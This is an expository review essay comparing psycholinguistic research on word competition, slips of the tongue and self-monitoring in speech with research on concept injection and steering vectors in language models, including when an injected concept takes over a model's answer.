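Naming single pictures is very different from ordinary talk. In *Semantic interference affects speech production by increasing disfluencies, not errors*, Rapoeye, Hartsuiker and Pistono (2023) asked 42 Dutch speakers to describe a dot's route through a network of eight pictures, each with a distractor printed on it. Half the distractors were related to their pictures. The dot crossed each network in 35 seconds instead of the usual 42, to put the speakers under pressure.

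Speakers were disfluent on 30% of the pictures they named correctly, compared with 18% and 21% in two earlier studies that used networks without distractors. Related distractors led to more disfluencies than unrelated ones. The increase was statistically significant for silent pauses and self-corrections, but not for "uh" and "um" or for drawn-out sounds.

The speakers said the distractor itself only 22 times in about 4,000 pictures. That was too few for the researchers to run a statistical test, and they concluded that interference increases disfluencies and not errors. However, 21 of the 22 errors involved a related distractor, a rate of about one per hundred pictures, compared with one in two thousand for unrelated distractors. Some of the self-corrections were probably errors too, because a speaker who says "the canoe, the kayak" has already said a wrong word. It seems safer to conclude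 that related distractors increased both disfluencies and errors, and that hesitation was much more common than error.

WEAVER++ explains the hesitations well, since a strong rival delays the target without replacing it. Dell's model better explains the lopsided errors. Rapoeye and colleagues attribute the hesitations partly to a monitor that intercepts wrong words before the speaker says them, so the hesitations alone can't show that words compete for selection.

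### Discarding the distractor

Mahon and colleagues explain the delay without any competition between words. People read a word faster than they name a picture, so by the time they have found the picture's name, they have already prepared to say the distractor. The prepared word occupies a response buffer, a short-term store for speech that is ready to be spoken, and they must discard it before they can name the picture. This is the response-exclusion account. (The buffer is an old idea. Levelt describes one in John Morton's theory of 1969.)

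The more plainly irrelevant the distractor is to the task, the faster a speaker can discard it. If the picture shows an animal, the speaker can rule out "house" at once, but "whale" takes longer because it is also an animal. This test for relevance is too crude to separate "zebra" from "whale".

One argument for this account is that rare distractors slow naming more than common ones. If words competed, a common word should compete more strongly, or frequency should make no difference. If speakers have to discard a prepared response, a common word causes less delay because they prepare it sooner and so can discard it sooner. A second argument is that "cheese" doesn't slow the naming of a mouse, although the two are closely linked. "Cheese" is not an animal, so speakers can discard it as easily as any unrelated word. Abdel Rahman and Melinger, who defend competition, suggest in reply to the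 second argument that a word from the same category activates a group of similar words, which all compete with the target, while a thematically related word like "cheese" activates only a few.

In their own experiments, Mahon and colleagues found that "whale" caused more delay than "zebra". To explain this, they added that a related distractor also makes the picture easier to understand. Closer distractors help more, which partly offsets the delay from discarding the word. Hutson and Damian's results fit the crude test but not this addition. Without the addition, though, the account no longer explains why "cheese" can speed up the naming of a mouse.

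The accounts also differ about timing. Competition should affect brain activity while the speaker is selecting a word, and exclusion should affect it shortly before speech begins. Krott and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity in 18 people as they named pictures shown for only a quarter of a second, so that nobody could read the distractor again. Related distractors changed the brain response at about 290 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and again at about 470, 540 and 660. One brain rhythm also became stronger about 165 milliseconds before speech. They concluded that each account explains part of the effect. They searched many time windows with a small group, so the exact times need confirmation, but a distractor plausibly interferes at more than one stage.

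### What the theories predict for injection

The simplest prediction was that a concept close to the model's own answer should take over at a lower injection strength than a distant one. Dell's arithmetic supports this only if the injection favours the features that distinguish the injected concept from the model's answer. Lindsey's method probably doesn't do this for a pair like "cat" and "dog", because the vector for "dog" still contains whatever "dog" shares with "cat", and adding that part strengthens both answers. If a transformer behaved like the small network, "dog" would need about 95% of the strength that "table" needs, a difference that an experimenter could easily miss.

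An experimenter could instead subtract the recording for "cat" from the recording for "dog", as Turner and colleagues did with "Love" and "Hate". The shared part then cancels out, and the vector pushes "dog" up and "cat" down. In the small network, "dog" would win at half the strength. The layer may also matter. If later layers are closer to particular words, a late injection should act more like activation sent directly to the word, and related concepts should have a larger advantage there. This is a looser inference, because activation in Dell's network decays at every step, while a vector stays in the residual stream unless a layer removes it.

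Concepts from the same category as the target should have the most consistent advantage over unrelated ones, while the advantage of thematically related concepts should depend on the prompt. "Menu" might easily displace "waiter" in a story set in a restaurant, but it might have no advantage over an unrelated word when the prompt asks only for the name of a job.

The response-exclusion account suggests a different experiment. If a model has a process that suppresses content that plainly doesn't fit the request, the wording of the request should change how strongly a concept must be injected to take over the answer. "Table" should need a stronger injection when the prompt asks for an animal than when it asks for any noun, even if the model would otherwise answer "cat" both times. A pure competition account could explain this too, since asking for an animal also makes animal words more active.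 The exclusion account also predicts that all animals will be about equally hard to suppress, however much they resemble a cat.

An injected concept can also interfere without causing an error. In Dell's model, "dog" can reach 90% of the activation of "cat" and the speaker will usually still say "cat", with no sign of how close the two were. In WEAVER++, competition delays the speaker, but a transformer runs through the same layers for every token and can't take longer over a difficult one. The competition should appear in its probabilities instead. Like the ratio in WEAVER++, each word's probability is its share of a total, but the exponential in the transformer's formula exaggerates the highest-scoring word's advantage. The share also determines which word the transformer writes, whereas in WEAVER++ it determines when the speaker selects the target.

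Suppose an injection lowers the probability of "cat" from 95% to 70% and raises the probability of "dog" from 1% to 25%. A model that always writes its most probable token will still answer "cat", and one that samples will answer "cat" in seven runs out of ten. An experimenter who checks only one answer would probably conclude that the injection did nothing, although it made "dog" 25 times as likely.

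## When an injected concept takes over a model's answer

To take over a model's answer, an injected concept has to overcome the answer's lead over it. That lead should be smaller for a related concept than for an unrelated one, but the related concept can still need a stronger injection. A little algebra gives a condition for takeover and shows how this can happen.

### A condition for takeover

Before the injection, the target has a logit z_t and the intruder has a lower logit z_i. Suppose an injection at strength α adds α·s_t to the target's logit and α·s_i to the intruder's. The slopes s_t and s_i are the amounts each word gains per unit of strength. The intruder has the higher score when

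z_i + α·s_i > z_t + α·s_t

If s_i is larger than s_t, this is equivalent to

α > (z_t − z_i) / (s_i − s_t)

The numerator is the target's lead over the intruder, and the denominator is the rate at which the intruder catches up as the vector's strength increases. If the vector raises the target at least as much as the intruder, the intruder won't catch up at any strength.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and "Rome" starts 4 points behind the target, "Paris" (all numbers here are invented). Each unit of strength of the Rome vector adds 3 points to "Rome" and 1.5 to "Paris", because the two cities have a lot in common. "Rome" therefore gains 1.5 points on "Paris" per unit and overtakes it above a strength of 4/1.5, or about 2.7. "Banana" starts 14 points behind, and each unit of its vector adds 3.5 points to "banana" and nothing to "Paris", so it overtakes "Paris" above 14/3.5,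 or 4. But if the Rome vector adds 2.5 points to "Paris" instead of 1.5, "Rome" needs a strength of 4/0.5, or 8, twice what "banana" needs.

The table shows how likely the intruder is in each case, counting only "Paris" and the intruder.

| Strength | "Rome", if "Paris" gains 1.5 | "Rome", if "Paris" gains 2.5 | "Banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 62% | 8% | 3% |
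| 4 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 18% | 97% |
| 8 | above 99.9% | 50% | above 99.9% |

As in Dell's network, being related to the target reduces the lead that the intruder must overcome, but it also makes the vector help the target. Relatedness also affects how suddenly the answer changes. "Banana" goes from 3% to 97% between strengths 3 and 5, while "Rome" in the middle column needs almost nine units of strength to go from 10% to 90%. If related concepts usually help the target, experimenters who sample many answers should see a mixture of target and intruder over a wide range of strengths for related concepts, and a more abrupt switch for unrelated ones. They could test this even if both kinds of concept took over at the same average strength.

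*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains the slopes using a simplified model. In this model, the vector acts directly on the last list of numbers before the logits, so every logit changes linearly with steering strength. A word's slope is its average log probability after texts about the concept, minus its average log probability after comparison texts. (The slope also includes an amount that is the same for all words, which cancels out.) A slope of 3 for "Rome" means that the word is typically e³, or about 20, times as likely after texts about Rome as after the comparison texts. A slope of 1.5 for "Paris" means about 4.5 times as likely, and a slope of 2.5 means about 12 times.

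This makes the choice of comparison texts important. "Paris" is probably more common in texts about Rome than in texts about desks, gondolas and laughter, so a vector made by Lindsey's method should raise its score. If the comparison texts were about other European capitals, "Paris" might be equally common in both sets. Its slope would then be zero, and "Rome" would overtake it at a strength of only 4/3, or about 1.3.

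### Why real models depart from the condition

In a real transformer the logits don't follow straight lines. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write them as

logits = W · N(h + αv + R(α))

Here h is the original list, v is the vector, and R(α) is everything later layers do differently because of the injection. N rescales the list to a standard size, and W converts it into logits. Because of the rescaling, a very strong injection makes h negligible. The logits then settle at values that depend only on v, so neither the prompt nor the target's lead affects them.

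The researchers tested the theory on eleven language models. As strength increased, a judge model found the injected concept in a growing share of answers, and the increase mostly followed an S-shaped curve like those in the table. In the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated.

A vector can also fail to make its intended word more likely. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and found that steering works when the vector lines up with the direction the model uses to output the word. Otherwise, the injection has no effect or unpredictable effects, even if the model represents the concept. In the condition, such a failure corresponds to an s_i close to zero.

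Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured this alignment for mathematical concepts and emotions in two models. The measure was the cosine between a concept's vector and the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For mathematical concepts, the median was 0.02 in one model and 0.01 in the other, about what two unrelated directions would give. For emotions, the average was 0.06 and 0.09. These are also small, but the difference suggests that a vector for sadness pushes the model towards writing "sadness" several times harder than an equally long vector for a mathematical concept pushes it towards writing that concept's name.

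The slopes may also depend on the question. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it while a small Gemma model answered multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. Whichever answer the model already preferred gained more from the vector, even when that answer was wrong. If concept vectors work like this, an intruder has to overcome both the target's lead and a steeper slope for the target. But this vector stood for correctness, a very broad property, and it isn't clear that a vector for Rome would behave the same way.

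Thresholds from one model are a poor guide to those in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested several steering methods on up to 36 models. In one method, the experimenter makes a vector from examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and adds it to a prompt without examples. Some models then performed the task well, but others did not improve at any layer or strength the researchers tried.

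### From no visible effect to incoherence

Lindsey injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1 at increasing strengths. When the injection was weak, the model typically said that it detected nothing, and its reply read normally.

An injected concept can change a model's answer even when the text looks normal. Gangloff injected mathematical concepts while a model answered prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?" He then fed the text back through the model without any injection and measured how strongly the model's activity pointed towards the concept. The measure rose by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge model that compared the text with an unsteered one detected no difference. When Gangloff instead inserted a single sentence about the concept, the measure rose by only 0.15, but the judge detected the difference. A judge may therefore fail to detect a change that is spread thinly over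 a whole text.

At somewhat higher strengths, the concept appears in an answer that is otherwise unchanged. The clearest example is Lindsey's "ocean" reply, which denied any injected thought and then called the ocean calm. The condition can explain this if it applies separately to every token. Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything in all 100 trials without an injection, so the words of the denial probably had a large lead over any alternative. After the denial, the reply could continue in many ways, no single word had much of a lead, and a small boost was enough to make "ocean" the next word.

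A control experiment fits this account. Lindsey injected concepts while the model answered unrelated questions that it normally answers no. The injections didn't produce more yes answers, but as injection strength increased, the model mentioned the injected concept more often in the rest of its reply.

Gangloff found a similar pattern with related concepts. He used twelve pairs in which one concept was broader than the other, as "rectangle" is broader than "square". When the smaller of his two models wrote about the narrower concept, injecting the broader one raised the frequency of the broader concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words. On prompts unrelated to mathematical concepts, the names of injected concepts stayed at or below 0.01 per 100 words. The related concept needed a much smaller boost to appear, although the judge model didn't detect its more frequent appearance either.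 Even this modest effect occurred only when the injection was about a third to a half of the usual size of the model's activity. Stronger injections made the text incoherent.

In Lindsey's experiments, stronger injections let the concept take over the model's answer. With "dust", the model wrote about an "almost insignificant speck of dust", as though it could see one. With "poetry", it ignored the question and began "I find poetry as a living breath". Lindsey calls this stage "brain damage". At high enough strengths the text is often garbled, which no longer counts as takeover.

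The condition suggests one reason why takeover gives way to incoherence. A vector for Rome also raises words such as "Italian". Suppose that "Italian" starts 9 behind "Paris" but has a slope of 4, compared with 3 for "Rome" and 1.5 for "Paris". "Rome" overtakes "Paris" at a strength of 2.7, and "Italian" overtakes "Rome" at 5. Above 5, the model gives "Italian" as the capital of France, so takeover by a sensible answer is possible only between 2.7 and 5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the probability of most words rises, peaks and then falls as the strength increases, while the probability of a few words with the steepest slopes keeps rising. They found the same pattern in real models.

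Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian observed the transition in longer texts in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026). They had thirteen models summarise conversations, news stories and scientific papers, and used steering to vary the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of the summaries. Above a strength of 2, quality dropped substantially. The models first made up facts that suited the steering, such as good news in a summary steered towards positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models tolerated stronger injections.

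The useful range of steering strengths was narrow here too. For the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In Llama 8B, the score for the injected topic rose up to strength 2, but at strength 5 both the score and the text quality fell. So the strongest injections can look weaker than moderate ones when measured by how often the injected topic appears in the output.

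Even weak steering reduces quality somewhat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steered models got worse at predicting ordinary text as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. In their theory, the loss initially grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a weak injection makes the loss about four times as large. A weak injection therefore does very little damage, which may be why it is so hard to see.

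A weaker injection is enough when the prompt also asks for the injected property. Braun and colleagues got larger effects from the same injection when they added such a request. The condition predicts this if the request gives the injected concept a higher starting score. By contrast, the models resisted steering towards toxicity up to a strength of about 2, which the researchers attribute to safety training. At that strength, the text was often close to breaking down, so the injection produced loops of toxic words instead of a toxic summary.

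### Error-correcting basins

The condition is linear, so it implies that even a small injection changes the scores a little. But several experiments suggest that models absorb most of a small disturbance, at least when many layers remain to process it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, disturbed the residual stream near the beginning of six models and measured the effect near the end. Small disturbances had little effect, a range the researchers call a plateau, but the effect rose steeply once the disturbance was large enough. It took a smaller disturbance to leave the plateau along vectors for concepts such as wealth or gender than along random directions or mixtures of two concepts. By the formula they fitted, an even mixture of two equally effective concepts has to be pushed only about 5% further than either concept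 alone.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, explain such plateaus by describing a model's activity as falling into basins separated by barriers. They moved the activity gradually in one direction and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up after several more layers. Within a basin, the layers brought neighbouring points closer together, so a small disturbance shrank. At a barrier, the layers moved points further apart, and activity on opposite sides ended up in different basins. In this picture, steering works when it pushes activity across a barrier.

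They found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. When Llama 3 8B Instruct began to answer "Why is the sky blue?", they pushed its activity into the refusal basin only at the first token of its reply. The model refused, and its activity stayed in the refusal basin at later tokens. Lindsey kept his injection on for the whole reply, but this experiment shows that one push can be enough to redirect it. Each new token depends on what the model has already written.

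An injection can also overshoot. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by adding the difference between its average activity on Chinese and on English text. They compared fixed strengths with a method that adjusts the strength at each token to bring the activity to the middle of the Chinese basin.

| How the strength was chosen | Chinese tokens | Non-Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
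| Fixed, without tuning | 59% | 19% |
| Fixed, tuned on other texts | 75% | 8% |
| Adjusted to land in the basin | 78% | 7% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 82% | 4% |

These figures are for general web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to a particular language. The adjustment helped, which supports the idea that basins matter, but a well-chosen fixed strength did nearly as well.

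Basins would change the takeover condition, because the slopes would be close to zero inside a basin and steep at a barrier. The intruder would gain little at first and then a lot at once. This could explain why weak injections seem to do nothing, although a large lead for the target could explain it equally well. Refusal and language are much broader than the concepts in most injection experiments, and it is unknown whether narrower concepts such as "cat" and "dog" have separate basins. If they share one, a related intruder could replace the target without crossing a barrier, which would be another reason to expect related concepts to take over gradually and unrelated ones abruptly.

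### Replacing a state and a rhyme

An injected concept can also replace something the model uses to reach its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", and it seems to get there by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then looking up the capital of Texas.

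The researchers identified features (similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder) that represent Texas. They suppressed these features and activated features for California, which they had taken from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". They hadn't injected Sacramento, so the later layers must have used the injected California features to find the capital. A judge that searched the answer for the word "California" would have missed this takeover.

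Some replacements needed a stronger injection, and in these cases the injected features didn't represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the computation. This is the most direct evidence that an intruder from the same category takes over more easily, though it rests on a few examples. The experiment also favours related intruders more than ordinary concept injection does, because the researchers suppressed Texas as well as adding California. Whatever the two states share could therefore do little to keep "Austin" ahead. With Texas suppressed, s_t would be low or negative, so the smaller gap would make it easier for the intruder to take over, without the injection also helping the target as it usually does.

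In another experiment, an injected concept replaced a planned word. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" could change the last word when the researchers did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens.

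The model also rewrote the rest of the line to suit the new ending. In one poem, it followed a line about the moon's "gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense and suits the poem, but it no longer rhymes. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The injection sometimes produced a closely related word, as when a line written with "rabbit" injected ended in "a timid hare".

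The rewriting resembles accommodation in speech, but the model changed several words because the concept was injected before the line began. "Green" and "rabbit" aren't related in meaning, but both can serve as the planned last word of a line. Similarly, California fits where a state is needed. Later steps may be able to use an injected concept if it is the right kind of item for the position, even if its meaning is quite different from the target's.

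These results are selected successes. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The results show that later layers can use an injected concept normally, but not how often they do.

### Telling a slip from a general breakdown

Someone who says "dog" for "cat" still has a working command of language, while aphasia affects much of what a person says. An injection can cause either an isolated error or a broad impairment, but only the isolated error should count as a slip.

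*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to cause the second kind. The researchers used transcripts of people retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Some speakers had Broca's aphasia, which makes speech fragmented and ungrammatical. Others had Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. For each type of aphasia, the researchers averaged a model's activity as it read the transcripts and subtracted its average activity on transcripts from speakers without aphasia.

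The researchers added the resulting vectors to models answering both the original prompts and new ones. Two experts labelled the answers of seven models, and at least one expert recognised the intended type of aphasia in 58% of them. The vectors had somewhat different effects. On new prompts, an expert recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it, but in only 13 of 77 answers steered towards Wernicke's. The experts also classed 77 answers as "model scrambles", which had repeated tokens, stray brackets and other faults that don't occur in human speech.

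In a takeover, a reader can name the injected concept, as when a model explains probability in terms of standing and sitting. Fluent, irrelevant speech of the Wernicke type could easily be mistaken for a takeover, but the aphasia vectors represent a way of speaking, and no single topic replaces Cinderella. The vectors for the two types of aphasia also point in similar directions, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.90, which suggests that much of each vector represents impaired speech in general.

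A model's probabilities may help distinguish a slip from a breakdown when the text alone doesn't. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a model that names pictures and measured how evenly it spread its probability over its vocabulary.

| Response | Flatness |
|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.27 |
| Word related in meaning | 0.39 |
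| Unrelated word | 0.59 |
| Made-up word unlike the target | 0.83 |

When the model said a related word, it still had fairly clear preferences. Unrelated words mostly appeared when those preferences had become much weaker, and made-up words when almost nothing was left of them. An injected concept should look different. At a strength of 5 in the invented example, "banana" is unrelated to "Paris" but has a probability of 97%. An unrelated word with a high probability therefore points to a takeover, and an unrelated word from a flat distribution points to a breakdown. (Repetitive text is an exception, because a model stuck in a loop can be very certain of its next token.)

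Damaged models also make different errors from people. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), real words that only sounded like the target never made up more than 3% of the model's responses, although some patients with aphasia produced many of them. This supports the expectation that similarity in sound matters little for injected concepts.

In the aphasia experiments, the researchers also switched off groups of attention heads until a model's answer looked aphasic, and succeeded in 54 cases. Removing the corresponding aphasia vector from the residual stream ended the aphasic pattern in 53 of them, but 52 of the new answers were scrambles. Removing random directions ended the pattern almost as often. The disappearance of an injected concept from a steered answer is therefore weak evidence of recovery unless the target returns.

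## How speakers notice their own errors

When speakers recover from a slip, they usually go on to say the target word. For example, someone says "dog", stops, and says "cat". The speaker must have noticed that something was wrong, but psychologists disagree about how. Some think speakers listen to themselves and compare what they hear with what they meant to say. Others think the competition between words itself signals a possible error. Both sides use "monitor" for any process that checks planned or finished words for errors.

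### The perceptual loop

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, proposed that people check their own speech with the system they use to understand others. A speaker starts with a message, such as the thought that the next dot is blue, and turns it into words and sounds. At first this is only inner speech, a plan for what the mouth will do. The comprehension system works out what the plan means. If it means "red", it doesn't match the message, and the speaker can stop. The speaker also hears the words once they are spoken, so the same system can catch an error then. Levelt called this the perceptual loop.

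He preferred it to the idea of a separate checker at each step of speaking for two reasons. People can already detect errors in other people's speech, so a second set of checkers would be redundant. Speakers also seem to know only what they intended to say and the resulting inner speech, not the steps in between.

### Repairs in descriptions of coloured dots

Levelt tested these ideas on 53 Dutch-speaking adults, who each described 53 patterns of coloured dots joined by lines. In the 2,809 descriptions he found 959 repairs, about one in every three descriptions. He used "repair" broadly. In 42% of the repairs, the speaker corrected an error. In 30%, the first wording was correct but not quite suitable, as when someone changed "a blue spot" to "a blue disc". Another 25% were hesitations or repetitions that changed nothing, so it is almost impossible to tell what the speaker had noticed.

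Because Levelt knew the colour of every dot, he could also count the errors that speakers left uncorrected. They gave 472 wrong colour names and corrected 218 of them, or 46%. Speakers in Meringer's collection corrected 50–63% of their wrong words, but Meringer could record only the slips he noticed himself. Levelt's figure only approximates how often speakers detected their errors, because some may have noticed an error and let it pass, and others may have misjudged the colour and said the word they meant.

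Speakers corrected 57% of wrong colour names at the end of a phrase, but only about 15% at the earlier position with the lowest correction rate. Levelt concluded that people pay more attention to their own speech as a phrase ends. Between a third and more than half of the corrected errors involved similar colours, most often "orange" for "pink". He analysed colour similarity only in corrected errors, so the analysis can't show whether speakers missed errors between similar colours more often.

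Levelt also proposed that speakers stop as soon as they detect a problem. When they corrected an error, they broke off in the middle of the wrong word in 23% of cases and stopped right after it in 48%. In the other 29%, they said at least one more syllable before stopping. They rarely broke off a word that was merely unsuitable (7%), perhaps because an unfinished word signals to the listener that it was wrong.

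The late stops fit the perceptual loop fairly well, since there is no obvious reason why a check built into word choice would be delayed by several syllables. But Levelt wrote that none of his findings were "remotely decisive", and he thought it was too early to reject the alternatives.

### Errors caught before speech

One of Levelt's speakers began a word with "v", almost certainly "verticale", then stopped and said "a horizontal line". Such quick stops are hard to explain if people detect errors only by hearing them. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) cites estimates that a speaker needs 350 to 400 milliseconds to hear an error, recognise it and stop. Nooteboom and Quené measured the time from the start of an error to the interruption and found two peaks, one at about 140 milliseconds and the other roughly half a second later. Speakers who stopped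 around the first peak must have detected the error before they could have heard it.

When Nooteboom and Quené drowned out the speakers' voices with loud noise, late detection was just as frequent, which suggests that the second peak doesn't depend on hearing. Lackner and Tuller had found that the effect of noise depends on the type of error. When speakers put the tongue or lips in the wrong place, as in "t" for "k", noise reduced detection from 92% to 84%. When they confused sounds like "b" and "p", which differ in the vibration of the vocal cords, it reduced detection from 72% to 19%. Speakers can probably feel where their tongue is, but they need to hear the vibration. All of these were sound errors, and the feel of the mouth wouldn't help someone notice that they had said "dog", correctly pronounced, instead of "cat".

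Speakers may also stop some errors without any trace in their speech, a process called covert editing. Baars, Motley and MacKay (1975) studied it by provoking slips. Participants read word pairs silently and said some of them aloud when signaled. The pairs before a spoken pair had their first sounds in the opposite order, so someone who should have said "mad back" might say "bad mack". Slips that produced real words were more common than slips that produced meaningless strings.

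Speakers' slips formed real words more often than nonwords. Speakers may have monitored their inner speech and suppressed more of the nonwords. Dell's network can also explain the preference without monitoring, because sounds that form a real word get extra activation back from that word. But the preference disappeared when the surrounding items were nonwords. This fits monitoring better, since people reading nonwords have no reason to reject a slip for being one.

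Motley, Camden and Baars later used pairs such as "hit shed", in which exchanging sounds produces a taboo word. Participants made fewer exchanges on these pairs than on harmless ones, yet their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose more, even on trials without a slip. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, takes this as evidence that speakers detected the taboo words internally and suppressed them. The skin response alone shows only that participants had registered the taboo word, and they might have noticed the possible exchange without being about to say it. Together with the lower error rate and the very early interruptions, it is good evidence that speakers edit before they speak. Researchers on both sides accept that this editing happens but disagree about the mechanism.

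### Conflict as a warning signal

In 2011 Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed that speakers can detect errors through conflict, their term for how close two words are in activation. When word choice goes well, one word is far more active than the rest. When two words are almost equally active, the choice is more likely to be wrong, so conflict can signal an error without the speaker comparing the word with anything.

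Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, define it as

conflict = ln(1 / |A(cat) − A(dog)|)

Here A is a word's activation at the moment of selection, and "cat" and "dog" are the two most active words. A difference of 0.1 gives a conflict of 2.3, and a difference of 0.01 gives 4.6. The bars make the sign of the difference irrelevant, so the monitor doesn't need information about which word was the target. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, compares this to a smoke detector, which warns of a likely fire without any knowledge of what a fire is.

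Burgess and Nozari simulated 50,000 attempts to produce the word "cat" in a version of Dell's network in which activation builds up gradually. Conflict averaged 2.6 standard deviations higher when the network chose the wrong word than when it chose the right one, so the two distributions overlapped only a little.

Burgess and Nozari then added a simple way to make repairs. The network chose a word at step 20 and replaced it if a different word was ahead at step 25. This corrected 76% of the errors but also changed 1.8% of the correct answers. Because only about 2% of answers were wrong initially, the network corrected roughly 760 errors and spoiled 880 correct answers in 50,000 attempts. When it made a change only if conflict exceeded 4.25, it corrected 62% of errors (about 620) and spoiled 0.7% of correct answers (about 340). Burgess and Nozari consider this reasonable, although one spoiled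 answer for every two corrections seems high for human speech.

The simple version also failed to reproduce an experiment in which people described cartoons set in a haunted hotel, in sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window". Speakers made more errors on the second noun, which was related to the first, and they also corrected a larger share of those errors. In the simulation, the share corrected fell slightly, from 62% to 59%. Burgess and Nozari therefore added a feedback loop that keeps a running average of conflict and strengthens the input to the network where conflict has been high. The loop represents speakers concentrating harder where they have had trouble.

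*Testing a conflict-based theory of self-monitoring for speech errors* explains that when conflict is high throughout the system, correct answers also have close rivals, so the monitor has more trouble telling them from errors.

### Monitoring in people with aphasia

If speakers detect errors by understanding their own speech, people with poor comprehension should be poor at noticing their errors. If speakers instead rely on conflict, detection should depend on how well their production system works. When the links in the network are weak, noise dominates, and high conflict no longer distinguishes errors from correct words.

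*Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, 2011) found that in 29 people with aphasia, error detection correlated strongly with production skills but not significantly with comprehension. Later studies also found the relation between production and monitoring in 62 children and in 20 English-Spanish bilinguals speaking their second language. In the people with aphasia, the estimated strength of a person's links between meanings and words predicted how many meaning errors they detected, while the strength of their links between words and sounds predicted their detection of sound errors.

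Individual patients also show that the ability to detect one's own errors doesn't always match the ability to understand speech. Some understand other people well and notice other people's errors, but miss their own. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a woman who could hear but had almost entirely lost the ability to understand speech or other sounds. She corrected many of her sound errors but ignored her meaning errors.

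Roelofs argues that such cases don't refute the loop. In his version, which he built into WEAVER++, the monitor compares the word that the comprehension system recognises with the concept the speaker selected. Brain damage could disrupt the comparison while leaving comprehension intact. The comprehension system also receives the speaker's own plan through an internal connection that it can't use for other people's speech, so damage could affect how speakers understand themselves and others differently.

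A second objection to the loop is that speakers would have to listen to inner and spoken words at almost the same time, like someone listening to an echo. Roelofs replies that people can cope with this. Wheeldon and Levelt asked participants to search for a sound in a word they were silently translating, and those who had to count aloud at the same time could still do the task. Nozari points out that counting delayed detection of the first sound by 62 milliseconds on average, even though counting is repetitive and needs little thought. Roelofs and Nozari agree that there is interference but disagree about whether it is serious enough to rule out an inner loop during speech.

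Nozari's main objection is that a comparison needs two things to compare. Speakers have a motor plan for their movements and separate expectations of how the result will sound and feel, but she knows of no evidence that they have one set of words for speaking and another for understanding. If the correct word is already available for comparison in the production system, it is unclear why the speaker didn't say it. She also notes that people with aphasia often reject a word without being able to supply the right one, especially after meaning errors, which suggests that they can detect an error without having the target word.

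That last observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone can know that the animal in a picture is not a dog and still fail to find the word "cat". The loop Levelt proposed compares meanings, so it needs the intended meaning but not the intended word, and it could produce the same behaviour.

Nozari also argues that Roelofs has given up the conscious, deliberate listening that made Levelt's theory distinctive. Roelofs (2020) replies in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* that a theory counts as comprehension-based if it uses the comprehension system, whether or not the checking is deliberate. He also questions the evidence for conflict monitoring outside language. In tasks with distracting stimuli, he and Lamers found that, compared with neutral trials, easy trials left people more distracted on the next trial, but difficult trials did not leave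 them less distracted. This suggests that conflict doesn't make people concentrate harder. The finding counts more against the feedback loop that Burgess and Nozari later added than against the use of conflict to detect errors.

Patient data are unlikely to settle the dispute. In Roelofs's theory, comprehension and comparison can fail separately, so a patient who comprehends well but monitors poorly doesn't contradict it. In Nozari's theory, people can set different thresholds for how much conflict counts as an error, so a missing correlation with production skill wouldn't necessarily contradict it. The link-by-link correlations are harder for Roelofs to explain, because his theory doesn't make clear why meaning errors should depend on one set of links and sound errors on another.

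### Meaning errors and sound errors

A larger study of stroke survivors found a different split, with people detecting an average of 39% of their sound errors and 38% of their meaning errors. In *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020) asked people with aphasia to name pictures. They counted an error as detected if the person rejected the word aloud or tried to correct it.

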